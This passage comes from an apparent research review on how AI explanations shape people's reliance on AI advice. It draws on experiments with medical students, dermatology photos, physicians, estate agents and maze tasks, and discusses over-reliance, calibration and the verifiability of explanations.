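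*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when a person's first answer differed from the AI's, each extra unit of confidence in the first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. It found no sign that this link differed between two kinds of AI support, but the data came from only 206 decisions by 27 people, and the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

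*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied on the AI's advice became more confident in themselves and in the AI, and this link did not depend on how confident they had been beforehand. An unsure person who follows advice may therefore feel more capable afterwards, whether or not the advice was good.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing explanations. In the study, 283 people predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a prediction from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then chose again. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw feature attributions either as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

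When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, the text explanation multiplied their odds of switching by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 4.9, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlighting had no clear effect. All three formats carried the same kind of information, so the information in the text can't fully explain why it persuaded people. Among people with no experience of AI, the text led 76.7% to correct a wrong first choice and 73.3% to abandon a right one.

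The study did not measure how sure people were, but it did record how long they took over their first choice. Those who took longer were less likely to switch. If a slow choice is a sign of doubt, unsure people resisted the AI more, contrary to the other evidence. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to a choice they had thought about in detail. Time is a poor measure of uncertainty because a slow choice could reflect either doubt or detailed thought. The effect of the explanation format did not clearly depend on how long people took.

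The fullest evidence comes from an experiment with 257 medical students in China. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave each student 15 cases with five possible medicines. Before seeing any advice, the students divided 100 points among the five according to how likely each was to be right. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence as the sum of the squared shares:

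confidence = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + *p*₅².

A student who put all their points on one medicine scored 1, one who split them 60 to 40 scored 0.52, and one who gave each medicine 20 points scored 0.2. The score measures how sure a student was of a specific answer without asking them to rate their confidence, and students had a financial incentive to report their shares honestly. It doesn't measure whether they had good reasons to be sure.

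The students then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in 73.4% of cases, and divided the points again. Half of them also saw a written rationale. Khanna and colleagues found that the rationale raised accuracy (the share of points on the right medicine) from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

When the advice was right, the rationale helped confident students more than unsure ones, contrary to the idea that unsure people benefit most from reasons. Among students whose first answers tended to be wrong, it added 14.9 points for the confident and 4.8 for the unsure. Among students whose first answers tended to be right, it added 5.0 points for the confident and a statistically unclear 3.6 for the unsure. When the advice was wrong, the largest loss was 12.4 points, among unsure students whose first answers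 tended to be right. These comparisons were exploratory, and they split the students at the median, which puts people with nearly equal scores into different groups.

Khanna and colleagues' model of belief helps to explain why confident people might gain more. When the AI recommends a medicine, an ideal reasoner multiplies their prior odds for that medicine by the strength of the evidence. If the AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four medicines, that strength is 0.73 ÷ (0.27 ÷ 4), or about 10.8. Khanna and colleagues assume that a rationale multiplies the odds again by a factor that depends on how persuasive it is. The table shows the results for a factor of 2.

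| Belief in the recommended medicine beforehand | After the advice alone | After the advice and a rationale | Added by the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 31% | 13 points |
| 8% | 48% | 65% | 17 points |
| 20% (no idea) | 73% | 84% | 11 points |
| 50% | 92% | 96% | 4 points |

In this model, a student with no idea already gives the recommended medicine a 73% chance of being right after the bare advice, so the rationale adds less. It adds most for someone who leaned fairly firmly towards another medicine, so it is most useful for correcting a mistaken belief. The model also makes the rationale equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong, so it offers no protection against bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* raises the possibility that an expert does better by checking the reasons against what they already know.

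The Chinese experiment and the earlier medical one may disagree partly because Jiang, Kahai and Yang measured acceptance and adoption, while Khanna and colleagues measured how much belief participants ended up placing in the right medicine. The unsure students also seem to have trusted the advice a good deal even without a rationale. A rationale might help more where unsure people start out wary of an AI.

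Khanna and colleagues also tested a format that roughly combined alternative advice with a confidence score. Half the students saw a single recommended medicine, and the other half saw the AI's top two with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Among students who got no rationale, showing two medicines lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 85.7% when the AI was right, which is consistent with extra options hindering acceptance. When the AI was wrong, it raised accuracy from 10.4% to 18.2%. The AI was wrong less often than it was right, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 68.1% with one medicine and 67.7% with two. Khanna and colleagues did not report whether the second medicine deterred unsure students more than confident ones, so their study does not directly test that part of the 2022 finding.

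## Does it matter whether the user's confidence is justified?

Two loan officers can feel equally sure that the baker will repay, even if one has usually been right about small businesses and the other usually wrong. Confidence is justified when it matches how often a person is right, which psychologists call calibration. The confidence score that Khanna and colleagues gave their medical students does not measure calibration, since a student who put all 100 points on the wrong medicine scored the same as one who put all 100 on the right one.

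Suppose the AI is right about 80% of loans, and that the officer and the AI make their mistakes independently. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If the officer alone is right 60% of the time, only the AI is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and only the officer is right in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The AI is therefore right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, or 73%. If the officer is right 90% of the time, the AI is right in only 31% of disagreements. The weaker officer should usually defer to the AI and the stronger one should usually keep their own answer, however sure either of them feels, so a helpful explanation would have to persuade only the weaker officer.

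### Students who started out right

Khanna and colleagues sorted the 3,855 decisions in their study by whether the student's first choice of medicine was right. The table shows the average share of points on the right medicine after the advice.

| First choice | AI's advice | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
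| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The rationale made little difference when the student and the AI were both right or both wrong. When only one of them was right, it moved the student towards the AI's answer. This added about 14 points for students who had started out wrong and subtracted about as many for students who had started out right.

Most of the damage came from the advice itself. Students who had picked the right medicine ended up with only 35.7% of their points on it after wrong advice, even when the AI gave no reasons. Deferring to the AI was reasonable on average, since the students scored 61.7% on a preliminary test from the same question bank, against 73.4% for the AI. If their mistakes were independent, the AI would be right in about 63% of the cases where only one of the two, student or AI, was right.

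That bet is worse for a student who is more accurate than average. The table below therefore splits the results again by the accuracy and confidence of students' first answers. Its last column weights the rationale's effects by how often the AI was right (73%) and wrong (27%).

| First answers | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
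| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

Students who were confident but less accurate, whom Khanna and colleagues call "overconfident novices", gained most. Those who were more accurate but unsure, the "humble experts", were the only group to lose overall. These names exaggerate the differences, because all the participants were fourth- to sixth-year medical students and an "expert" was a student above the median.

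The evidence is also stronger for the novices' gain than for the experts' loss. When the AI was right, the rationale helped less accurate students 10.1 points more if they were confident than if they were unsure, with a standard error of 4.4. When the AI was wrong, the rationale harmed unsure students 9.3 points more if they were more accurate than if they were less accurate, but the standard error was 6.3, so that difference could be due to chance.

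A finer split by accuracy alone suggests a simpler explanation, that the best students lost the most points mainly because they would otherwise have put more on the right medicine. Without a rationale, the four quarters of students, from least to most accurate, would have put 9.2%, 11.5%, 13.3% and 25.5% of their points there when the AI was wrong. The rationale lowered those shares by 2.6, 4.6, 5.2 and 10.0 percentage points, which are relative losses of 28%, 40%, 39% and 39%. Wrong reasons therefore seem to have been about as persuasive to the best students as to most of their classmates.

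### Why wrong advice can come with good reasons

Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's reasons for wrong advice may look no worse than its reasons for correct advice, even to competent students. People tend to hesitate and hedge when they explain a judgement they are unsure of, which warns the listener. A language model generates its rationale from the case and its own recommendation, with no separate signal of whether the recommendation is correct, so the prose is equally fluent either way.

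In their model, the factor by which a rationale multiplies the reader's odds is e^(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the rationale seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily good reasons sway the reader. An ideal reader would use a different multiplier:

chance of seeing this rationale if the advice is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the advice is wrong.

If right and wrong advice come with equally good rationales, this ratio is 1 and an ideal reader would ignore the rationale. Any reader with λ above zero becomes too sure of the advice.

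The ratio changes if the reader can check the content. Suppose a doctor finds a flaw in 10% of the rationales for right advice and in 40% of those for wrong advice. Finding a flaw should multiply the doctor's odds that the advice is right by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and finding none should multiply them by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The rationale therefore gives this doctor evidence about the advice, but it can only persuade a reader who cannot find flaws. The model leaves out this ability to check a rationale, which is different from knowing the answer beforehand.

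Nobody in the experiment rated the rationales, so it is an assumption that they were equally good, but the students' behaviour fits it fairly well. Khanna and colleagues worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. Without a rationale, students responded to right advice as if the AI were 83.9% accurate and to wrong advice as if it were 75.8% accurate. With a rationale, the figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. The rationale therefore raised the credibility of right advice by only about one point more than that of wrong advice. The AI's true accuracy was 73%, so students already relied on it too much without a rationale, and the rationale increased that over-reliance.

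The rationale also made students' confidence less justified. On a scale from 0.2 to 1, their confidence after wrong advice was 0.840 without a rationale and 0.886 with one. After right advice it rose by less, from 0.890 to 0.922. The already small gap in confidence between right and wrong advice therefore shrank by more than a quarter.

Seeing the AI's top two medicines with probabilities had helped students resist wrong advice, but it didn't protect them from a persuasive rationale. When the AI was wrong, adding a rationale cut these students' accuracy from 18.2% to 11.6%, compared with a fall from 10.4% to 7.3% among students who saw a single medicine. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplify the harm of explanations, perhaps because a persuasive rationale resolves the doubt that the probabilities had raised.

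"Amplify" is too strong, because adding a rationale reduced accuracy on wrong advice by 36% among students who saw probabilities and by a similar 30% among those who saw one medicine. With a rationale, the students who saw probabilities were still more accurate on wrong advice, though their advantage shrank from 7.8 points to 4.3. They were slightly less accurate overall, at 70.4% against 72.1%, because they did worse when the AI was right.

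### Lay people judging moles

Unlike medical students, people who use a chatbot to check a mole usually know very little medicine. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 of them. After a short tutorial, each participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title.

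Everyone saw the AI's prediction. One group saw it with only a confidence score. The others saw a heat map of the areas that counted most, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written rationale from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how many percentage points each display raised or lowered participants' accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
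| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's department, reports the same results for the published version: a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 21 with the rationale.

The displays rank the same in every column, so those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. People with the rationale did best overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. This is the persuasive pattern again, and it left participants less accurate than the AI. Across all displays, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction.

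How accurate must an AI be before a rationale is worth adding? Compared with the confidence score, the rationale added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the rationale raises average accuracy when

4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. The same calculation for the medical students, using a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, gives about 44%. Both AIs were comfortably above their threshold.

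The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, although they might come to trust it less. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. The threshold rises to 80% if the mistakes the rationale causes are three times as bad as the ones it prevents, and to 93% if they are ten times as bad. At 93%, the AI in the experiment would no longer be good enough.

For moles, the two kinds of error have different consequences. Mistaking a nevus for a melanoma causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, while the reverse mistake can delay cancer treatment. Across all displays, the AI raised accuracy on nevi by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, which could be chance. It therefore helped lay people almost entirely by reducing false alarms.

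The 58% is also a rough figure. Neither the rationale's extra gain (p = 0.18) nor its extra loss (p = 0.11) was statistically significant on its own, and the estimate of the loss rests on only two wrong predictions per participant. The evidence is stronger that the rationale widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice, as persuasion would (p = 0.03).

Lay people were poor judges of the text explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right, low-quality text explanations helped participants about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar images and about 11 points more than low-quality heat maps. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report on the published study, Zewe adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

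Xu and colleagues produced the rationales in a way that made them unlikely to reveal a wrong diagnosis. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and that diagnosis, and told it to explain the diagnosis using only criteria it was certain of. In one case, the classifier had misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. The rationale cited mismatched halves, a standard warning sign that the mole partly showed. A rationale that also had to list evidence against the diagnosis might have had a different effect, but no group saw one.

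### Do physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for an average of six years. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the four displays, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians were resilient. Their explanation is again that experts check a rationale against what they know, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion.

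But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because their task was much harder than the lay people's. They looked at photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, with autocomplete from a list of 445 diseases. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, copying every mistake would have lowered their accuracy on those images by only about 11.5 points, while the lay people with rationales lost 21.1 points.

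Accuracy is also a poor measure of over-reliance when there are so many possible answers. A physician might think a rash is eczema, see the AI's wrong suggestion of psoriasis, and switch, when the patient in fact has Lyme disease. The physician has followed wrong advice, but accuracy doesn't change because the first diagnosis was also wrong. In the lay people's task, which had only two possible answers, anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a right one, so each such switch lowered accuracy. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of their resistance to it.

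The physicians may simply have been slow to follow any advice. The AI's diagnosis was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the physicians' first diagnoses were right only about 33% of the time, up from 11.5%. They often didn't put a correct suggestion first. They used the AI more freely as a source of possibilities, and the right answer appeared among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, up from 16%.

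Physicians improved most with only a prediction and confidence score (by 25.8 points) and least with the rationale (by 17.7). Zewe reports that clinicians perform best without an explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

The rationale seemed to make physicians' confidence more justified. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with the AI and a rationale. For lay people, rationales weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. These results support the idea that physicians act as checkers more directly than their steady accuracy does, because they show how well people knew when they were right.

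Physicians and lay people did tasks of different difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They used "deferential" for participants who got images right only when the AI was right. Deferential participants were 6.7 percentage points more common among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and people with less expertise in skin disease were also more often deferential. These results are the study's best evidence that experience makes people less likely to defer to the AI.

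It is still not conclusive, because the label "deferential" also covers people who follow their own judgement and get it wrong. A student who ignores the AI and enters a different wrong diagnosis counts as deferential. Less experienced people make more such mistakes, so they would be labelled deferential more often even if they copied the AI no more than physicians did.

The definition creates a similar problem for the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with. Before seeing the AI's advice, they scored 65.8% and the others scored 72.5%, a difference of less than one image in twelve. By definition, deferential people ended up wrong on both images that the AI got wrong, and many had probably been wrong about at least one of them from the start. That alone could account for most of the difference.

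### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half the participants in each group made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their own with the AI's hidden. Everyone therefore diagnosed each image twice, which made the effort in the two conditions more comparable.

Showing the AI's answer first made no clear difference to final accuracy, either for lay people (p = 0.65) or for physicians (p = 0.57), but it may have made people defer more to the AI. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher when the answer came first, although this could be chance. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that saw rationales. Columbia DBMI, describing the published version, also reports that showing rationales first produced particularly strong deference in physicians.

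People can defer more to an AI without their overall accuracy changing, because the gains from following right advice can cancel out the losses from following wrong advice. If the finding about deference holds, a physician's protection against wrong advice depends on having a diagnosis in mind before reading the AI's reasons. A physician who would check those reasons at the end of an examination may be led by them if they appear at the start.

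### Why the studies seem to disagree about experts

According to Xu and colleagues, expertise protects people from wrong advice, while Khanna and colleagues found that the most competent students lost the most. Much of the disagreement comes from what "expert" means. Xu's physicians had more experience, but Khanna's students did far better on their own task, scoring 61.7% on five-option questions that resembled their exams, compared with the physicians' 11.5% on open-ended diagnosis. Wrong advice could therefore lead the best students to abandon correct answers, which few of the physicians had to begin with.

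The two groups also treated the AI differently. The students moved a long way towards its recommendation even when it gave no reasons, while the physicians often did not rank its correct suggestions first. Someone who is slow to accept any advice will look resilient when the advice is wrong. Medical students, the only kind of participant the studies share, were open to persuasion in both.

A fairer test of expertise would give wrong advice to experienced people who usually get the task right without help. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) comes closer to this.

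In that experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of AI support. Written explanations led them to over-rely on the AI. Correct explanations misled them into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and explanations full of errors made their performance worse when it was right.

These readers were evidently checking the content, but checking didn't always prevent mistakes. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still accompany the wrong diagnosis. Looking for flaws, as the imaginary doctor does, helps only if flawed reasons come with wrong advice more often than with right advice.

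Specialists can benefit from explanations too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. The explanations raised their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without melanoma, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The average combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the gain could come from catching errors or from accepting more good advice.

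### Correcting confidence before the task

All these explanations came with a particular piece of advice. *Knowing (Not) to Know* instead tested whether explaining how an AI works in general, before any advice, could make people's confidence more accurate. The loan officer might learn, for example, that the system gives great weight to how long a business has traded. If they had never thought this important, they might begin to doubt their judgement of young businesses.

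In the first of two experiments, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four flats. For each flat they chose whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, without seeing the AI's answer. Before starting, half of them saw curves showing how each feature of a flat, such as its size or age, affected the AI's predictions.

The agents were badly overconfident. Without the curves, they expected to get 54.2% of prices within 10% of the true figure but got only 10.8%. With the curves, they expected 43.7% and got 14.4%, an improvement that could be due to chance. The gap between confidence and performance shrank from about 43 points to 29, mostly because the agents expected less of themselves. Their opinion of the AI's accuracy did not clearly change.

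Agents who saw the curves delegated 54% of the flats instead of 41%, and the average error across all flats fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The curves made no difference to errors on flats agents had chosen to keep before seeing any details, so the agents had not simply learned to price flats better. The benefit appeared only when they could look at a flat and judge whether they were likely to get it right. Even so, the AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, so most agents would have done better to delegate everything.

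The second experiment asked 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Overconfidence fell from 11.8 points to 4.2, and accuracy after delegation rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The explanation lowered people's confidence only when it contradicted their own reasoning, because those who saw that the AI's reasoning was much like theirs had no cause to doubt themselves.

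This experiment also measured participants' confidence on each loan, which matters because a person can be well calibrated on average without knowing which of their answers are wrong. The researchers had found in advance that people were right about 80.5% of the time on one set of loans and 46.2% on a harder set. Without an explanation, participants' confidence was 69.8% on the easier loans and 67.5% on the harder ones. With an explanation, it was 66.2% and 61.0%. The gap in confidence grew from 2.3 points to 5.2, but remained much smaller than the gap in accuracy, which was about 34 points.

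Lower confidence helped here because people were overconfident. It could harm someone who is competent and already unsure, like the "humble experts" among the medical students. Neither experiment tested this risk, because participants chose whether to delegate without seeing the AI's answer, so they never had to judge whether a particular piece of advice was wrong.

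## When do explanations help users catch the AI's mistakes?

To reject bad advice, a user needs some way to tell it from good advice. Designers hoped explanations would provide one, because the reasons given for bad advice shouldn't make sense. In early experiments, people given explanations made better decisions than people working alone, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them catch mistakes. The AI was usually far more accurate than they were, so they could have improved simply because the explanations persuaded them to follow its advice. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87.0% on its own.

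### An AI no better than its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed the AI's advantage by choosing questions on which it was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. The AI scored 84%, 84% and 65%.

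Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a feature attribution that highlighted influential words for reviews, and a rationale of one or two sentences for logic questions. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by accepting every recommendation.

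On the beer reviews, people in the main study scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the highlighting did not improve their score further. No explanation clearly beat the plain confidence score on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written or selected the explanation.

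On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the averages hid these effects. The effects suggested that explanations persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad, and much of the later research took up that problem. Written rationales had a similar effect in the later experiments on moles and medicines.

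However, the logic questions were a severe test because one of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer option, right or wrong, in the same tone and at about the same length. Real explanations of wrong answers may sometimes be less convincing, which would make the mistakes easier to catch.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlighted words were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people working alone had judged these particular reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

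Few participants seem to have used the explanations to look for mistakes. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Of the 138 who mentioned using the explanations, 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said the highlighting had helped them skim the text. Checking was rarest on the logic questions, perhaps because judging an argument for an answer takes about as much thought as answering the question.

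### Is checking worth the effort?

If people skip checks because they are too much work, then making checks easier should reduce over-reliance. A person can work out the answer alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. If they are right, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

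Suppose a person earns 50 cents for finding the right exit from a maze, and an AI picks the right exit 80% of the time. Accepting its answer earns 40 cents on average and takes no effort. Solving the maze alone earns 50 cents, minus the effort *s*. Checking the route the AI suggests takes effort *v*, and one time in five the route is wrong and the person has to solve the maze as well. On average, checking is therefore worth

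50 − *v* − 0.2*s*.

The table shows what each option is worth, in cents, for some invented levels of effort.

| Maze and explanation | Effort to solve (*s*) | Effort to check (*v*) | Solve alone | Check | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, route drawn on the maze | 2 | 2 | 48 | 47.6 | 40 |
| Hard, route drawn on the maze | 15 | 3 | 35 | 44 | 40 |
| Hard, route described in words | 15 | 12 | 35 | 35 | 40 |

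The person would do best to solve the easy maze alone, and would catch the AI's mistakes without any explanation. In the hard maze, a drawing of the route makes it worthwhile to check the AI's answer. Without a drawing, the person does better to accept the answer, even if given a description in words, because that takes too long to follow. If the right exit earned only one cent, accepting would be best in all three cases.

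Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI chose the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its suggested route went through a wall.

The researchers first varied the difficulty, using grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, over-reliance was higher in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Drawing the route made no clear difference in the easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the hard ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the account predicted the direction of the effect better than the difficulty at which it would appear.

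They then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the drawing with written directions for the same route, such as "left, left, up, right". In both medium and hard mazes, people given directions over-relied on the AI more than people given the drawing. Those given directions did no better than people who got no explanation.

In the hard mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

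Over-reliance disappeared in one version, in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong answers. The colour also showed them the error, so they didn't have to check the route themselves. If a system can detect that its route crosses a wall, it could look for another route instead of showing the wrong one.

Even the ordinary drawing gave people an unusually good way to test the AI's answer, because the route it showed went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never otherwise. A rationale for a loan decision or a diagnosis seldom has such a visible flaw. The experiments show that people will check an explanation when checking is easy and conclusive, but most explanations are hard to check, and checking them doesn't settle whether the answer is right.

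On this account, the more accurate an AI is, the easier checking has to be to be worth doing. If the AI is wrong with probability *q*, checking is better than accepting when *q*(50 − *s*) is greater than *v*. For the hard maze with a drawn route, that means when the AI is wrong more than 8.6% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time there, a person would do best never to check, and would miss every mistake.

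The person who checks a prediction may also not be the one who benefits from the check. If the loan officer wrongly refuses the baker, the baker bears most of the loss, and nobody may ever find out that the prediction was wrong. The officer therefore gains little by spending ten minutes on the accounts. A more readable explanation makes the prediction easier to check, but a bank could also give the officer more reason to check by reviewing a sample of refusals. Cognitive forcing instead makes accepting advice take more effort, because people have to think before they see or accept it.

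### Answers that are quick to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally, about mazes and other tasks, that explanations lead to human-AI synergy only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper compares this to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long time, but anyone can check one by looking at each link in turn.

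Explanations of the same type, such as highlighted text, can differ in whether they let the user check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so. The user can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI says a film review is positive and highlights a line praising the special effects. The review may go on to call the film terrible, so the user has to read all of it to check the answer.

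Verification can make even a poor AI useful. In one of the paper's examples, a person who can identify 80% of images works with an AI that identifies only 10%. If the explanations reveal perfectly when the AI is right, the person can accept those answers and work out the rest alone. Their accuracy becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%,

which is better than either could do separately.

The paper treats verifiability as a matter of degree. A drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would still save most of the work. But even a complete route may not help if the question changes. If a maze has three usable exits and the task is to find the nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show whether the others are closer. The paper conjectures, without experimental evidence, that people would need to see the shortest route to all three, so checking the advice would include looking at the alternatives.

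The paper's main evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies, sorted by whether the explanations allowed verification. All five tasks with explanations that allowed it showed synergy. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three did, but people also achieved synergy in those tasks with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

That division is suspiciously clean. The paper classified the tasks after the results were known, so hindsight may have influenced which explanations counted as verifiable. One of the five successes, an experiment on quiz questions, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the studies without synergy because the AI outperformed top players. A fairer test would measure verifiability beforehand, for example by timing how long people take to tell right answers from wrong ones with each explanation, and then check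 whether it predicts synergy.

The paper also qualifies this claim, noting that an explanation can expose a serious flaw without proving which answer is right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the patient may still have cancer, since an AI can be right for the wrong reason, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

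### Decisions with no quick check

No explanation can verify a prediction whose outcome depends partly on chance, like the one about the baker. *In Search of Verifiability* describes two hypothetical loan applicants with identical files. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. If we judge reliance by the outcome, a loan officer who accepted both predictions was right to accept the first and wrong to accept the second.

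The paper therefore proposes judging the officer's strategy. On this view, people rely on an AI appropriately if they follow it whenever they should expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong. This standard is fairer to the officer but harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how well the officer and the AI would each do on a given kind of case.

An explanation may still help the officer check the facts behind a prediction. If the system gives two late card payments as its main reason, the officer can ask the baker about them and may learn that someone else with the same name made those payments. This would catch an error in the data, but the officer still wouldn't know whether the baker will repay.

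Used-car prices are a similar case for anyone without a price guide. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing an AI's answer, and about half also saw a feature attribution. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that its answers were right only half the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing.

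Across the 12 cars, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected. The explanations had no clear overall effect on either kind of switch. Their correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of this size, and with helpful switches it was 0.039.

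Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations had two opposing effects, which partly cancelled out. They asked participants how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they held it responsible for the result. They then estimated how these perceptions were linked to harmful switches, in standardised units where 0 means no link:

- Perceived transparency had a direct link of −0.255, so people who found the AI clearer were harder to mislead, other things being equal.
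- They also thought it more competent, which was linked to more harmful switches (0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211).
- And they held it more responsible, which was too (0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217).

The total is 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall. But showing an explanation raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, so the explanation's effect on harmful switches through perceived transparency was very small, about 0.03 (0.173 × 0.192).

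The questionnaire also came after the task, so people's behaviour may have affected their trust: those who had often followed the AI may have concluded that it was competent. Only the explanations were assigned at random, so the study is better evidence that perceptions of the AI are correlated with over-reliance than that explanations cause it.

The finding about responsibility fits the maze experiments. Someone who considers the result the AI's responsibility has less to gain from getting it right, like someone who earns one cent per maze.

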